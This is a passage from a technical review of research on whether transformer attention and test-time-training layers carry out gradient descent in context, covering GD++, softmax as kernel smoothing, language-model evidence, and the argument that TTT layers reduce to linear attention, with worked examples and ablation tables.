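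$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat w^{\top}\sum_i y_i x_i\right]}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\sum_i y_i x_i\rVert^2}$$

The gradient step is therefore the closest that one linear layer can come to a better algorithm, but it isn't very close. For the problems that von Oswald and colleagues used, a short calculation shows that the best single step removes only about half of the squared error of always guessing zero.

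The theorem describes the lowest point of the training loss. According to Mahankali and colleagues, a parallel paper by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett shows that training reaches that point, at least for an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Both groups, and Ahn and colleagues in another 2023 paper, also considered inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. For such inputs, the best layer takes a *preconditioned* step, in which a fixed matrix rescales the directions before the layer compares an example with the query. The outer loop fits this matrix to the usual spread of inputs, so the layer can't adjust it for each prompt.

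Changing the targets has much less effect. Mahankali and colleagues generated them with nonlinear functions, including randomly weighted neural networks of any depth, and proved that the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss. If the layer has an inner objective, it comes from the architecture at least as much as from the task.

### Deeper models and GD++

With more layers, training has real choices to make. Stacking the construction from Proposition 1 gives one gradient step per layer, but when von Oswald and colleagues trained a model that applied the same linear layer twice, it beat two steps of gradient descent. A variant that they named GD++ matched it. In GD++ each layer updates the targets as before and also changes the inputs:

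$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma A\,x_j, \qquad A = \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$$

The change helps because gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The sharpest curvature limits the step size, and steps of that size make little progress in the flattest direction. The eigenvalues of *A* measure these curvatures. In the running example they are about 2.62 and 0.38, a ratio of 6.9. GD++ changes a curvature of λ to λ(1 − γλ)², which shrinks the large ones most. With γ = 0.2, the eigenvalues become 0.59 and 0.33, and the ratio falls to 1.8.

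The first layer still predicts 7, but it also moves the two inputs to (0.6, −0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), and the query to (0.2, 1.4). The second layer can then take a step of 2 instead of 0.5, which brings the prediction to 5.48. This is closer to the exact fit, 6, than the prediction of 5 from two plain steps of 0.5. Without the change to the inputs, a second step of 2 would overshoot to −1.

This also explains why GD++ appears in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. A layer makes its prediction from the inputs it receives, so changing those inputs only helps the next layer.

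A more serious reason for suspicion is that von Oswald and colleagues introduced GD++ after plain gradient descent had failed to fit, and GD++ has extra numbers to adjust. For a model with five separate layers, they had to tune ten numbers, a learning rate and a γ for each layer. With enough adjustable numbers, one could make almost any method match. Still, ten is few compared with the model's 2,420 weights, which come from five layers of four 11-by-11 matrices.

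The values of γ also have support independent of the fit. Von Oswald and colleagues read them off the weights of two-layer models trained with 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples per problem, and found 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029. More examples make the curvature steeper, so γ should be smaller, and a separate calculation from the curvatures alone gave best values close to those observed.

The evidence is weaker for deeper models. For the five-layer model, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones raised the loss in most training runs, perhaps because rescaling one layer can compensate for another in ways that a simple correction misses. The match also worsened on inputs far from the training range. In models with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues clipped all values to between −10 and 10 in both the network and the gradient-descent version, so some of the agreement on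 extreme inputs could come from the clipping.

Theory only partly supports this. According to Mahankali and colleagues, Ahn's group proved that a generalized form of GD++ corresponds to a critical point of the training loss for linear transformers of any depth. The loss has no slope at a critical point, so training could stop there, but better solutions may exist.

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) gave the best reply to the suspicion, and they didn't start with GD++. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, they trained linear transformers to fill in the hidden corner of a matrix, typically a 2-by-2 corner next to a visible 18-by-18 block. They then simplified the trained weights instead of proposing an algorithm and measuring the fit. They merged similar values, dropped small ones, and checked that the model still performed as well. Each layer needed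 only one attention head, whose matrices reduced to three numbers.

A short update rule remained. Its intermediate results stayed close to the network's at every layer, with an average squared difference below 0.0006 per entry. The same rule appeared with attention limited to fewer dimensions, and with the data split among heads that represented separate machines. When the hidden corner is a single number, the rule is GD++.

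### Rival algorithms and the limits of matching

Lutz and colleagues relate their rule to the Newton–Schulz method, an old iterative way of inverting a matrix, rather than describing it as gradient descent, and they prove that it converges at second order. Close to the solution, each iteration of such a method roughly squares the error, so that 0.01 becomes 0.0001, while a step of gradient descent only multiplies the error by some fraction. This difference matters most when curvature differs widely between directions. The matrices in these experiments stretched some directions about a thousand times more than others, and because curvature grows with the square of the stretch, the curvatures differed by a factor of around a million.

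In an older dispute, Fu and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers learn second-order methods rather than gradient descent. They had found that the predictions of successive layers matched those of Newton's method, at roughly three iterations per middle layer, while gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match them. For linear attention, at least, part of this disagreement is about what to call GD++. It takes gradient steps on the targets while improving the curvature of the inputs, so it can reasonably be called either gradient descent or a second-order method.

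Akyürek and colleagues reported in 2022 that transformers trained on regression problems can also learn ridge regression if they have enough capacity. This fits the proof by Mahankali and colleagues, in which ridge regression is the target and a one-layer model falls short of it.

Testing a network's outputs can't settle which algorithm it uses if the test inputs are badly chosen. If a tester uses only inputs that don't overlap, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 2 and 4, one gradient step of size 0.5 gives the weights (1, 2), and so does ridge regression with a penalty of 1. The two methods agree on these inputs for any other targets too. On the overlapping inputs of the running example, however, the gradient step predicts 7 and ridge regression predicts 4.

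Harder problems distinguish the methods only if the methods make different errors. On noise-free data with enough examples, every competent solver approaches the same answer, so an accurate deep network's final output reveals little about how the network computed it. Researchers can compare intermediate layers instead, as Fu and colleagues did, but this adds another adjustable parameter, the number of iterations that corresponds to one layer.

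A perfect match on every possible input would identify only the function, and the last section showed that quite different procedures can compute the same function. Evidence about the weights or intermediate values reveals more about the procedure, so the weight averaging in the one-layer experiment and the rule that Lutz and colleagues extracted are stronger evidence than another set of overlapping error curves.

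### Softmax attention

The results so far are for linear attention, but most language models use softmax in at least some of their layers. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head couldn't match the error of a gradient step, and that adding a second head narrowed the gap considerably. The unwanted parts of the two heads' trained matrices had almost equal and opposite values, so they largely cancelled, much as the two-head argument in the last section suggests. The two heads still matched gradient descent less exactly than linear attention did. Layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each token, also increased the error and weakened the agreement with gradient descent, though on much larger inputs it helped the transformer outperform gradient descent.

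Softmax did help when inputs and targets arrived as separate tokens. In this setting, a two-layer model with a softmax first layer learned to match one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Just before its error dropped, its first layer became sensitive to each token's next neighbour. This suggests that the first layer had learned to copy each target next to its input, leaving the second layer to take the gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues couldn't get this to work with a linear first layer.

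More recent papers treat softmax as a different algorithm instead of a noisy version of the linear one. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, start from the fact that for vectors of length one, the squared distance between an example and the query is $2 - 2\,x_i\cdot q$. The exponential inside softmax is therefore, up to a constant, a bell-shaped function of distance. Such a function is a kernel, which means that it equals a dot product between transformed versions of the two vectors. One gradient step from zero on a linear model of the *transformed* inputs gives

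$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, k(x_i, q)$$

where *k* is the kernel and *n* is the number of examples. This is attention again, with $k(x_i, q)$ as the score. A final softmax over the classes turns the result into probabilities.

The test was a classification task with five classes, 100 examples and inputs of five entries each. A trained linear layer closely matched one ordinary gradient step. A trained softmax layer closely matched one kernel step, after a search for the best kernel width and step size. The softmax layer classified better on hard problems because training could adjust its kernel width to the task. The linear layer often misclassified queries where a small class was surrounded by many examples from other classes, even when the query itself was among the examples.

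Some of their softmax models used other strategies. Most of these attended to the examples nearest the query and copied their labels, while others attended to the most distant examples and ruled out those labels. The same architecture and task can therefore produce more than one strategy.

The softmax layer's method is also only loosely gradient descent. Softmax divides by the sum of all the scores, which Dragutinović and colleagues describe as a learning rate that adapts to the context. This rate also depends on the query, and falls when many examples lie close to it. Ordinary training fixes its learning rate before any query arrives and produces one model for all queries, whereas softmax attention in effect produces a separate model for each. More literally, the layer computes a weighted average of the labels, giving more weight to examples near the query, which statisticians have called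 kernel smoothing since the 1960s. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that this description fits a single attention layer as well as a gradient step does, and argued that gradient descent is the better description only for deeper models, which refine their targets repeatedly.

In one setting softmax matches a known optimizer exactly. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider examples with labels of +1 or −1. They multiply each input by its label to get $z_i$, and score weights θ by the exponential loss

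$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}$$

The gradient is minus the average of $e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}z_i$. Dividing it by the loss itself gives

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta\cdot z_j}}\; z_i$$

and the fractions are exactly softmax weights. If the last token holds the current θ, one softmax layer can add this sum to it and so perform one step of *normalized* gradient descent. Unlike the linear layers above, this one writes down its weights explicitly, as part of a token.

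As the loss falls, plain gradient descent slows down much more than the normalized version. With two one-entry examples, $z$ = 1 and $z$ = 2, the loss at θ = 0 is 1, and both methods move θ by 1.5 times the step size. At θ = 1 the loss is about 0.25, and the plain method moves θ by 0.32 times the step size, while the normalized one moves it by 1.27 times.

Zhang and Cao then studied a layer trained to imitate one step of plain gradient descent. They proved that, with enough examples per problem, the layer converges to normalized gradient descent instead. They take this as a sign that transformers may discover algorithms that differ from the one they are trained to imitate.

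A more ordinary explanation also fits their result. A softmax layer always divides by the sum of its scores, so under this training it can't drop the normalization, but it can learn a step size that compensates on average. With inputs of variance σ², the loss on a typical training problem is close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, and the trained step size is about $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times the teacher's. The two factors cancel, so the student nearly copies its teacher on typical training problems but departs from it elsewhere.

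The departure matters in practice when Zhang and Cao apply the trained layer repeatedly, because the loss then drops well below its typical value in training and the normalization keeps the steps from shrinking. They prove that the direction of the weights approaches the one that separates the two classes with the widest margin, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the number of repetitions. A test on single steps from ordinary starting points would have missed almost all of the difference between teacher and student.

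### From small models to language models

Von Oswald and colleagues extended their results to language models only as a hypothesis, which they expected to explain a limited part of what such models do. In a 2023 follow-up, *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and a larger group trained transformers to predict the next element of sequences produced by hidden linear rules, so that each element serves as the target for the one before it. They reported that these models also fit a linear model to the sequence by gradient-based steps, and that the same mechanism could then solve regression problems given as examples. This is a better analogue of language models than the earlier experiments because nobody had trained the models directly on such problems.

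The regression models' prompts contain all the information they need, whereas a language model has often already learned the answer. If a prompt pairs iron with Fe and gold with Au and then gives sodium, fitting to the two examples cannot produce Na. The examples mainly indicate what the task is, and the model retrieves the answer from what it learned in training.

Dai, Sun and colleagues nevertheless made the claim outright for language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022). They dropped the softmax from the attention formula and split the sum into one part for the prompt's examples and another for everything else. Regrouping the multiplication turns the examples' part into a matrix added to the one the layer would have used without the examples. They called this addition a meta-gradient update.

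The algebra is correct but proves very little, because any sum of value-key products is a gradient step on the dot-product loss from the last section. The description therefore fits a network with random weights as well as it fits a trained one.

They also compared GPT models that had read some examples with the same models after fine-tuning on those examples. To make the comparison fairer, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, using each example once and in the same order as in the prompt. Some of the similarities they listed, such as that both changes act on attention, follow directly from this set-up, but others were measured. The change from reading examples resembled the change from fine-tuning more than it resembled a random change. But a random change usually makes a model worse, and two changes that both improve it might resemble each other for that reason alone. The attention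 patterns had a similarity of at most 0.687, on a scale where identical patterns score 1.

Two replies from 2023 did the most to weaken the claim that learning from a prompt works like fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues found that untrained models, which learn nothing from examples, get similarity scores comparable to those of trained models. They also pointed out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, while fine-tuning sends error signals back from the output to every layer. A version of gradient descent restricted to information from earlier layers gave better similarity scores.

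Shen and colleagues objected that the supporting experiments used models trained specifically to learn from examples, which language models aren't. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they found that learning from the prompt and gradient descent changed the output probabilities differently and responded differently to the order of the examples. Order-dependence alone wouldn't rule out every kind of gradient descent, since the delta rule's steps also depend on order. But together with the other differences, it leaves little support for the equivalence in language models.

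Later researchers have mostly moved from asking whether language models do gradient descent to comparing several candidate algorithms. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the 2022 one) tested 12 open language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, on sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has an unseen state that changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step, and the task was to predict the next symbol. The language models usually approached the best possible predictions as the sequence grew longer, but no single known algorithm matched them across all 75 processes and all sequence lengths.

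The comparison ruled out one classical method, which explicitly estimates the parameters of the hidden process. The remaining candidates fell into three groups. Two groups predict from a short window of recent symbols, one using a linear description of the window and the other a nonlinear one. The third uses statistics on how often symbols follow one another.

They then looked inside one of the models, Qwen-3-1.7B, for the quantities each candidate would compute. Because a network can contain information it never uses, they also replaced the relevant part of the activations with values from a different sequence and checked whether the prediction changed to match.

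The two tests often gave conflicting results. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, the statistics of single neighbouring symbols were easy to read from the activations, but replacing those statistics had almost no effect on the prediction. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the best estimate of the hidden state was also readable, but even replacing a layer's entire activation at that position did not steer the output. Much of the earlier evidence on language models showed only similarities and involved no such intervention, so these results are a reason to discount it further.

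The short-window predictors had the strongest effect overall, and Dai and colleagues conclude that language models seem to learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations". Their evidence supports "finite-window" better than "gradient-descent-like", because they fitted the linear version of the predictor in three ways, two using gradient descent and one using ridge regression, and treated all three as a single class. The interventions are therefore better evidence of which recent symbols the model uses than of how it computes their weights.

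## Explicit update loops that reduce to attention

The attention layers in the last two sections can carry out a gradient step without running an optimizer. In test-time-training (TTT) layers, by contrast, the code explicitly computes a loss, takes its gradient and changes weights while the model reads its input. But Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, argue that a broad class of these layers is better understood as linear attention than as a memory that trains itself at test time.

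### One token through a TTT layer

The term is older than the layers. In 2020 Yu Sun and others used it for adjusting a trained model to each unlabelled test input, so that the model would cope better with unfamiliar data. In 2024 Sun and a larger group built the idea into a layer whose memory is itself a small model. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) sets out the procedure. Slow weights first turn the token into a key, a value and a query, as in attention. The layer then feeds the key to the inner model $f_W$, compares the output with the value, and takes a gradient step:

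$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\nabla_W\,\ell\big(f_{W_{t-1}}(k_t),\, v_t\big)$$

Finally it feeds the query to the updated model and outputs the result, $o_t = f_{W_t}(q_t)$.

With a linear inner model and squared-error loss, the layer is DeltaNet. On the running example (keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), values 2 and 4, query (1, 2), step size 0.5), it ends with weights (2.5, 1.5) and outputs 5.5, as before. TTT-MLP uses a two-layer network, so its gradient steps can change both the features the network computes from a key and the value it returns for those features.

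The outer loop trains the projections and step sizes by backpropagating through the inner updates, as Loo, Tumma and colleagues explain in *ParaTTT* (2026). As with DeltaNet, the outer loss doesn't include the inner loss.

### Larger chunks and stale gradients

As in DeltaNet, each gradient depends on the weights after the previous token's update. DeltaNet's chunked algorithm can handle this dependence only because its update is linear in the memory. That method doesn't work for a nonlinear memory, so developers usually use slightly outdated gradients. TTT-MLP computes the gradients for each batch of 16 tokens at the weights from the start of the batch. LaCT, a later design, makes one update per chunk of hundreds or thousands of tokens. It also applies the weights from the start of the chunk to queries, so the memory can't carry information between tokens in the same chunk. A separate attention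 branch with a short window handles dependencies within the chunk.

This scheduling can change what the layer computes. If both running examples fall into one batch and the memory starts at zero, both gradients are computed on an empty memory. The second write then doesn't subtract the 1 that the first contributed, so the prediction is 7 instead of 5.5. Linear attention also gives 7. *DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that gradient steps on the squared error are exactly linear attention if the layer evaluates every gradient at fixed zero weights. A squared error in the code therefore doesn't guarantee that each write corrects for the ones just before it.

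*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* shows that the loop itself can also be removed, even when the updates use momentum (where part of each step carries over into the next), decay, and a different learning rate for every token. As long as all the gradients in a chunk are computed from the chunk's starting weights, the final memory is a weighted sum of those gradients, which a processor can compute all at once. Over 65,536 tokens, the result differed from the step-by-step version by less than two parts in a million, which is within rounding error.

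Titans adds momentum and weight decay to the batched scheme. LaCT's inner model is a two-layer network that multiplies two projections of its input, and it is trained by gradient descent on the dot-product loss rather than the squared error. ViTTT (ViT³ to its developers) is an image model that also uses the dot-product loss, and its memory consists of a gated layer and a small convolution. According to *Vision-TTT* (Kong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), ViTTT takes only one gradient step per image, on all the patches together.

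### The theorem

Liu and colleagues, who work mainly at NVIDIA, assume that the inner model ends in a linear layer without a bias. They write it as $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, where φ stands for everything before the last layer. Suppose the memory takes one gradient step per token, from token 0 to token *t*. Then the output is

$$o_t = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{t} g_i\,\phi_i(k_i)^{\top}\Big)\,\phi_{t+1}(q_t), \qquad g_i = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f_i(k_i)}$$

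The subscript on φ shows when the layer evaluates it, since the earlier layers of the inner model also change. The expression has the form of linear attention, with $\phi_i(k_i)$ as the key, $g_i$ as the value and $\phi_{t+1}(q_t)$ as the query. Momentum changes only the values, multiplying each $g_i$ by a factor that depends on how long its influence lasts.

The proof applies the identity between gradient steps and attention, which Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber traced back to 1964, to the last layer of the inner model. The identity holds for every linear layer trained by gradient descent. Nobody concludes from it that ordinary training involves no learning, so the fact that a TTT layer can be written as attention doesn't by itself show that the layer isn't learning.

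One step in the paper's treatment of LaCT also fails in general. LaCT orthogonalizes the accumulated update, rescaling the matrix so that it is equally strong in every direction it affects, whereas the rewritten formula orthogonalizes each token's contribution separately and then adds the results. In a memory that holds a single number, orthogonalizing leaves only the sign. If the step size is 1, momentum carries earlier gradients over in full, and the tokens contribute 3 and then −1, the accumulated updates are 3 and 2. Both are positive, so the memory rises by 1 twice. In the rewritten formula, the two contributions have opposite signs and cancel. Liu and colleagues eliminate this problem in the last stage of their simplification of the same layer, when they remove orthogonalization.

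### What the new labels leave out

Within an ordinary linear attention layer, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the slow weights. In the rewritten TTT layer, earlier tokens can also affect the key and value.

The values are the simpler case. With squared error and a linear memory, they are the scaled errors from DeltaNet's parallel form, which are 1 and 1.5 in the running example. Computing the 1.5 still involves error correction, even though the result is now called a "value".

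With the dot-product loss, by contrast, $g_i$ is just the step size times the original value. The new label is then accurate for the last layer, but the features still change. A minimal two-layer inner network shows the effect. It multiplies its input by θ and then by *w*, both initially 1. The first token has key 1 and value 2, and a dot-product step of size 0.5 moves both weights to 2. If the next token's key is 2, its feature, which serves as the key in the rewritten form, is θ × 2 = 4. If the first token's value had been 0, neither weight would have moved and that feature would have been 2. The second token's effective key therefore depends on the first token's value, which can't happen in a linear attention layer.

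Loo and colleagues had to deal with this dependence to make nonlinear memories faster. They point out that once all the gradients are known, the memory follows a linear recurrence, which existing fast code can compute in parallel. But the gradients depend on the memory, so their algorithm guesses the gradients, computes the memories that would follow, derives new gradients from those memories, and repeats. The true sequence of updates is the one this procedure leaves unchanged. With two rounds on 4,096 tokens, the algorithm was as accurate as TTT-MLP's batched approximation and 32 times faster.

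ViTTT fits the new description best. If it takes a single step on the whole image, it computes every gradient at the same starting weights, so no patch's effective key or value depends on what the layer has learned from another patch, and only the queries' features change.

### Reversing the gradient

Liu and colleagues support their algebraic argument with an experiment. They reason that if the inner loop really stores associations, making it store them badly should hurt performance. So they trained new models from scratch with the sign of the inner updates reversed, which makes the inner loss rise at every step. The perplexity of the 760-million-parameter LaCT language model improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. In a LaCT model that generates new views of a scene, image quality fell from 25.94 to 25.85 decibels, and ViTTT's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 79.34% to 79.61%.

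Their explanation is that the outer loop compensates by flipping the sign of the values. In a simple additive memory, ascent on the dot-product loss subtracts each value where descent would add it. If the slow weights produce −2 and −4 instead of 2 and 4, the memory ends up the same and the layer still predicts 7.

*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, states this as a proposition that also covers nonlinear features. It applies to a memory with a linear last layer, the dot-product loss, and an output that passes through a further matrix *P*. Any such layer that descends has a counterpart that ascends and returns the same outputs. The counterpart starts with the signs of *P* and of the last layer's weights reversed. At every step, its features are identical and its last-layer weights are opposite, so the reversed *P* restores the sign of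 the output. In the two-weight network, the counterpart starts with *w* at −1 instead of 1 and ascends. The first token moves *w* to −2 and θ to 2. A query of 3 then gives −12, and reversing the sign gives 12, the same output as the descending network.

Where this symmetry holds, the outer loop can learn the same set of functions with ascent as with descent. We should therefore expect similar scores after retraining whether or not the layer works as a memory, so the test can't distinguish the two cases. Hu adds that two training runs may still reach different solutions despite the symmetry, and that any optional steps in the layer must also preserve it. In ViTTT's code, the ascent option reverses the gated layer's updates but not the convolution's, so the sign change would have to apply only to the gated branch.

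If LaCT meets the conditions for the symmetry, and its starting weights are as likely to be negative as positive, then the ascending and descending models differ only as two runs with different random starts would. The gap of 0.24 between them would then be training noise, and any other difference of that size in the same experiments might be noise too.

The squared error has no such symmetry. Reversing its gradient and flipping the values to compensate gives an update that writes the target *plus* the memory's current prediction. In the running example, the first write is the same as under descent, but the second becomes 0.5 × (4 + 1) = 2.5 instead of 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5. The layer then predicts 8.5, compared with 5.5 under descent and 7 for linear attention, so ascent makes the interference between overlapping keys worse.

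Hu trained a small model of this kind with descent and with ascent. It read 12 labelled examples from eight classes and then classified a new one. Over three runs each, descent reached 79.5% accuracy and ascent 70.4%. The direction mattered, but ascent still did far better than guessing, which would give 12.5%. The outer loop can probably compensate for much of the harm from ascent, for instance by learning keys that overlap less. These models were tiny, and Hu doesn't claim the gap would be the same in a language model.

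### Extra steps, queries and keys

Liu and colleagues ran three other tests. In the first, they increased the number of inner gradient steps in trained models without retraining them. The inner loss usually fell, but performance on the task got steadily worse. This is good evidence that a lower inner loss isn't what the rest of the model needs, but weak evidence that the layer isn't doing gradient descent, because the outer loop had tuned the keys, values and step sizes for a fixed number of steps. Liu and colleagues also attribute the decline to a mismatch with training. Von Oswald's one-layer transformers, which match a gradient step almost perfectly, also diverged when applied repeatedly at full strength.

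In the second test, the layer read its memory with the key instead of the query. LaCT's perplexity was 16.18, slightly better than the baseline, and the two image models' results barely changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that the query doesn't retrieve anything from a stored map. But a key can also retrieve stored content. In the running example, reading with the second key returns whatever the memory associates with inputs like (1, 1), including part of what it stored for the first token. Kong and colleagues share one projection between queries and keys in their image model simply to save parameters. The test result counts against the idea that a query looks up a separate set of keys, but a memory that returns what it has stored for similar tokens would produce the same result.

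For the third, they plotted the queries and keys of a trained LaCT model and found that the two formed visibly different clusters. An inner model trained on keys is then given queries unlike its training inputs, which makes accurate recall unlikely. The plots cover only LaCT, though. Ordinary attention also computes queries and keys with separate matrices, and nothing forces them to overlap, so the finding would be more informative with the same plots for ordinary attention.

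### Taking the machinery apart

The most informative experiment removes parts of the layer one at a time. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the layer | Language model perplexity (lower is better) | New-view quality in dB (higher is better) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full TTT layer) | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Update only the last layer of the inner model | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
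| Remove weight normalization | 16.31 | 25.93 | 79.63% |
| Replace the inner network with one linear layer | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39% |
| Remove per-token learning rates | 16.12 | 25.70 | 79.39% |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 | 79.39% |
| Remove orthogonalization | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

(ViTTT lacks some of these parts, which is why its figure sometimes repeats. In the last row it loses a different kind of gradient normalization.)

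The final row is plain linear attention with a learned starting matrix. Its perplexity is 0.37 worse than the full layer's and 0.87 worse than that of the best variant, which updates only the last layer. The paper's introduction gives 0.87 as the full TTT model's advantage, but the table shows 0.37.

That version is the strongest evidence for Liu and colleagues' argument. Freezing the features removes the only difference between a dot-product TTT layer's writes and additive ones, and the models did slightly better with frozen features on all three tasks. If the noise is around 0.24, the 0.50 improvement in perplexity may be partly luck, but there is no sign that letting the features change helps.

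The last step towards linear attention increased perplexity. Nearly all of the increase came from removing orthogonalization, which alone raised perplexity from 15.97 to 16.80. Orthogonalization came into these layers from an optimizer and has no counterpart in standard linear attention.

Each row of the table is also a separately trained model, and the table compares only their scores. The results show that these designs can do without most of the machinery, but not that the full and reduced layers compute the same function. One practical difference suggests that they don't. Liu and colleagues show that updating the features or normalizing the weights is enough to prevent the layer from running in parallel. Once they froze the features and removed the normalization, they could run it in parallel at up to four times the speed.

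### Removing the error from a trained layer

LaCT and ViTTT both use the dot-product loss, so none of these tests covers layers that compute a prediction error. Hu examined three released models with such layers, two using TTT-Linear and one using TTT-MLP.

The released code turned out to differ from the textbook delta rule. It normalizes the memory's prediction before comparing it with the target, which at the start of training gives every prediction almost exactly the same length. For a prediction *y* of fixed length and a target *v*,

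$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - v\rVert^2 = \text{constant} - y\cdot v$$

so the squared error pushes the memory in the same direction as a dot-product loss on *y* would, and the explicit error correction cancels. It comes back as training gives the entries of the prediction different scales. In the trained models, the part of the gradient that comes from the prediction was on average 25% to 32% as large as the whole gradient. This isn't a share of the total, because the parts can partly cancel.

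Hu then changed the inner updates of the two TTT-Linear models without retraining them and measured perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

| Inner update | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction term removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction term removed, size of each write restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
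| Sign reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Removing the prediction term makes the models about 3% worse, and restoring the size of each write hardly helps, so weaker updates are not the only cause. Freezing the memory multiplies perplexity by 4.2 and 4.5, so the models clearly depend on writing to it. But a frozen memory can't record anything about the passage, so this result provides little evidence about whether the memory has to correct its errors.

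The 3% figure is also an imperfect measure of error correction. Removing the prediction term doesn't leave a purely additive write, because the normalization still makes the update depend on the memory's contents. The learned steps are also small. In the 760-million-parameter model, a plain delta-rule write using each layer's typical step size would remove between 0.1% and 4% of its error, although normalization makes that only a rough guide. Removing the term hurt performance only slightly, or even improved it, near the start of each 2,048-token window and generally hurt more later on, which is consistent with an effect that builds up over many writes. Hu tested the models on a single book, which they may have seen in training. The most direct test of what the prediction term is for would be whether the models can replace an old fact with a new one, and Hu didn't run it.

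Reversing the sign of the update was catastrophic here and harmless for Liu and colleagues, mainly because Hu did not retrain the slow weights, so the values and the readout were still adapted to descent. The test shows that a trained model depends on the direction of its updates, but not whether training could have produced an equally good model that uses gradient ascent.

### Do writes that depend on the memory help?

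If a TTT layer performs no better when its updates depend on its current memory, then linear attention is a fair description of it in practice, even if its formulas allow more. Several 2026 experiments give conflicting evidence on this.

In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a common framework for these layers and varied one part at a time, in models of up to 410 million parameters. The squared error and the dot-product loss performed about equally well. A single nonlinearity helped, while deeper inner networks tended to hurt. These findings mostly support Liu and colleagues, but the experiments used chunks of 256 tokens and computed every gradient using the weights from the start of the chunk, so the squared error could correct only for what earlier chunks had written. DeltaNet, which corrects at every token, did clearly better than additive linear attention in the earlier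 comparison, so how much the error term helps may depend on how promptly the layer applies it.

Li and colleagues tested directly whether dependence on the memory matters, using a LaCT-style language model of about half a billion parameters. One version computed each gradient at the current memory. The other computed every gradient at the memory's starting weights, ignoring all earlier writes. On three tests of finding a single item in a long text, the second version averaged 37.87% against 28.25% for the first, but its lead came entirely from the easiest test, where it scored 90.85% against 44.85%. It did worse on the other two, scoring 15.80% against 28.10% and 6.95% against 11.80%.

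They think the problem is that nonlinear memories are hard to train in a single pass. When they fitted standalone memories to a fixed set of keys and values, a linear memory could reach a lower error than a two-layer network after one pass, and the two-layer network did better only after several. So they gave each of the two layers its own target and delta rule, which makes both problems linear. In the same LaCT-style model, this raised the average to 50.47%, and it fell to 36.02% when they stopped the second layer from updating. This suggests that a memory can benefit from correcting its own errors if its update rule can do so effectively within one pass.

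Loo and colleagues report something similar for gradients that take account of every earlier token. Their models, with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, predicted text and recalled information from documents better than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. Both of those models have linear memories, so a nonlinear memory seems to help. But the comparison is between whole designs, so it doesn't isolate the changing features as the cause.

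### Loops outside the reduction

Liu and colleagues limit their theorem to inner models that end in a linear layer without a bias. They expect the results to extend to Titans, which meets that condition, but did not test it because no implementation was available.

The theorem holds for any loss on the inner model's output, but the choice of loss affects how much the inner loop has to do with the task. In LaCT the slow weights supply both the input and the target, so a low inner loss can mean very little. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces the usual target with the model's internal state at the next position, computed after the model reads the next token. A memory that fits this target well has learned something about what comes next. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) shares one memory among several layers of the model, so the sum in the theorem would have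 to run over layers as well as tokens.

Liu and colleagues exclude end-to-end test-time training, which Tandon and others proposed in 2025. NVIDIA's page on the research distinguishes this method from layers that bind keys to values. In end-to-end training, the error signal comes from the final task loss, such as the cross-entropy of the predicted text, and travels back through the network. Each linear layer that changes still accumulates products of error signals and inputs, so the 1964 identity applies to it. But the error signals now depend on the whole network and the actual text, so no formula for a single layer can supply them. The sign symmetry also fails because the target is now the next word of the document, which the outer loop can't flip the way it can flip a value vector produced by its own slow weights.

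## Rewriting the effect of a context as a change of weights

TTT layers overwrite weights as they read, whereas an ordinary softmax transformer reads its prompt with every weight frozen. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a prompt still affects such a model exactly as a particular change to its weights would. The central step of the proof is one line of algebra that uses almost nothing specific to transformers, so it also applies to models that learn nothing.

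### The rank-one patch

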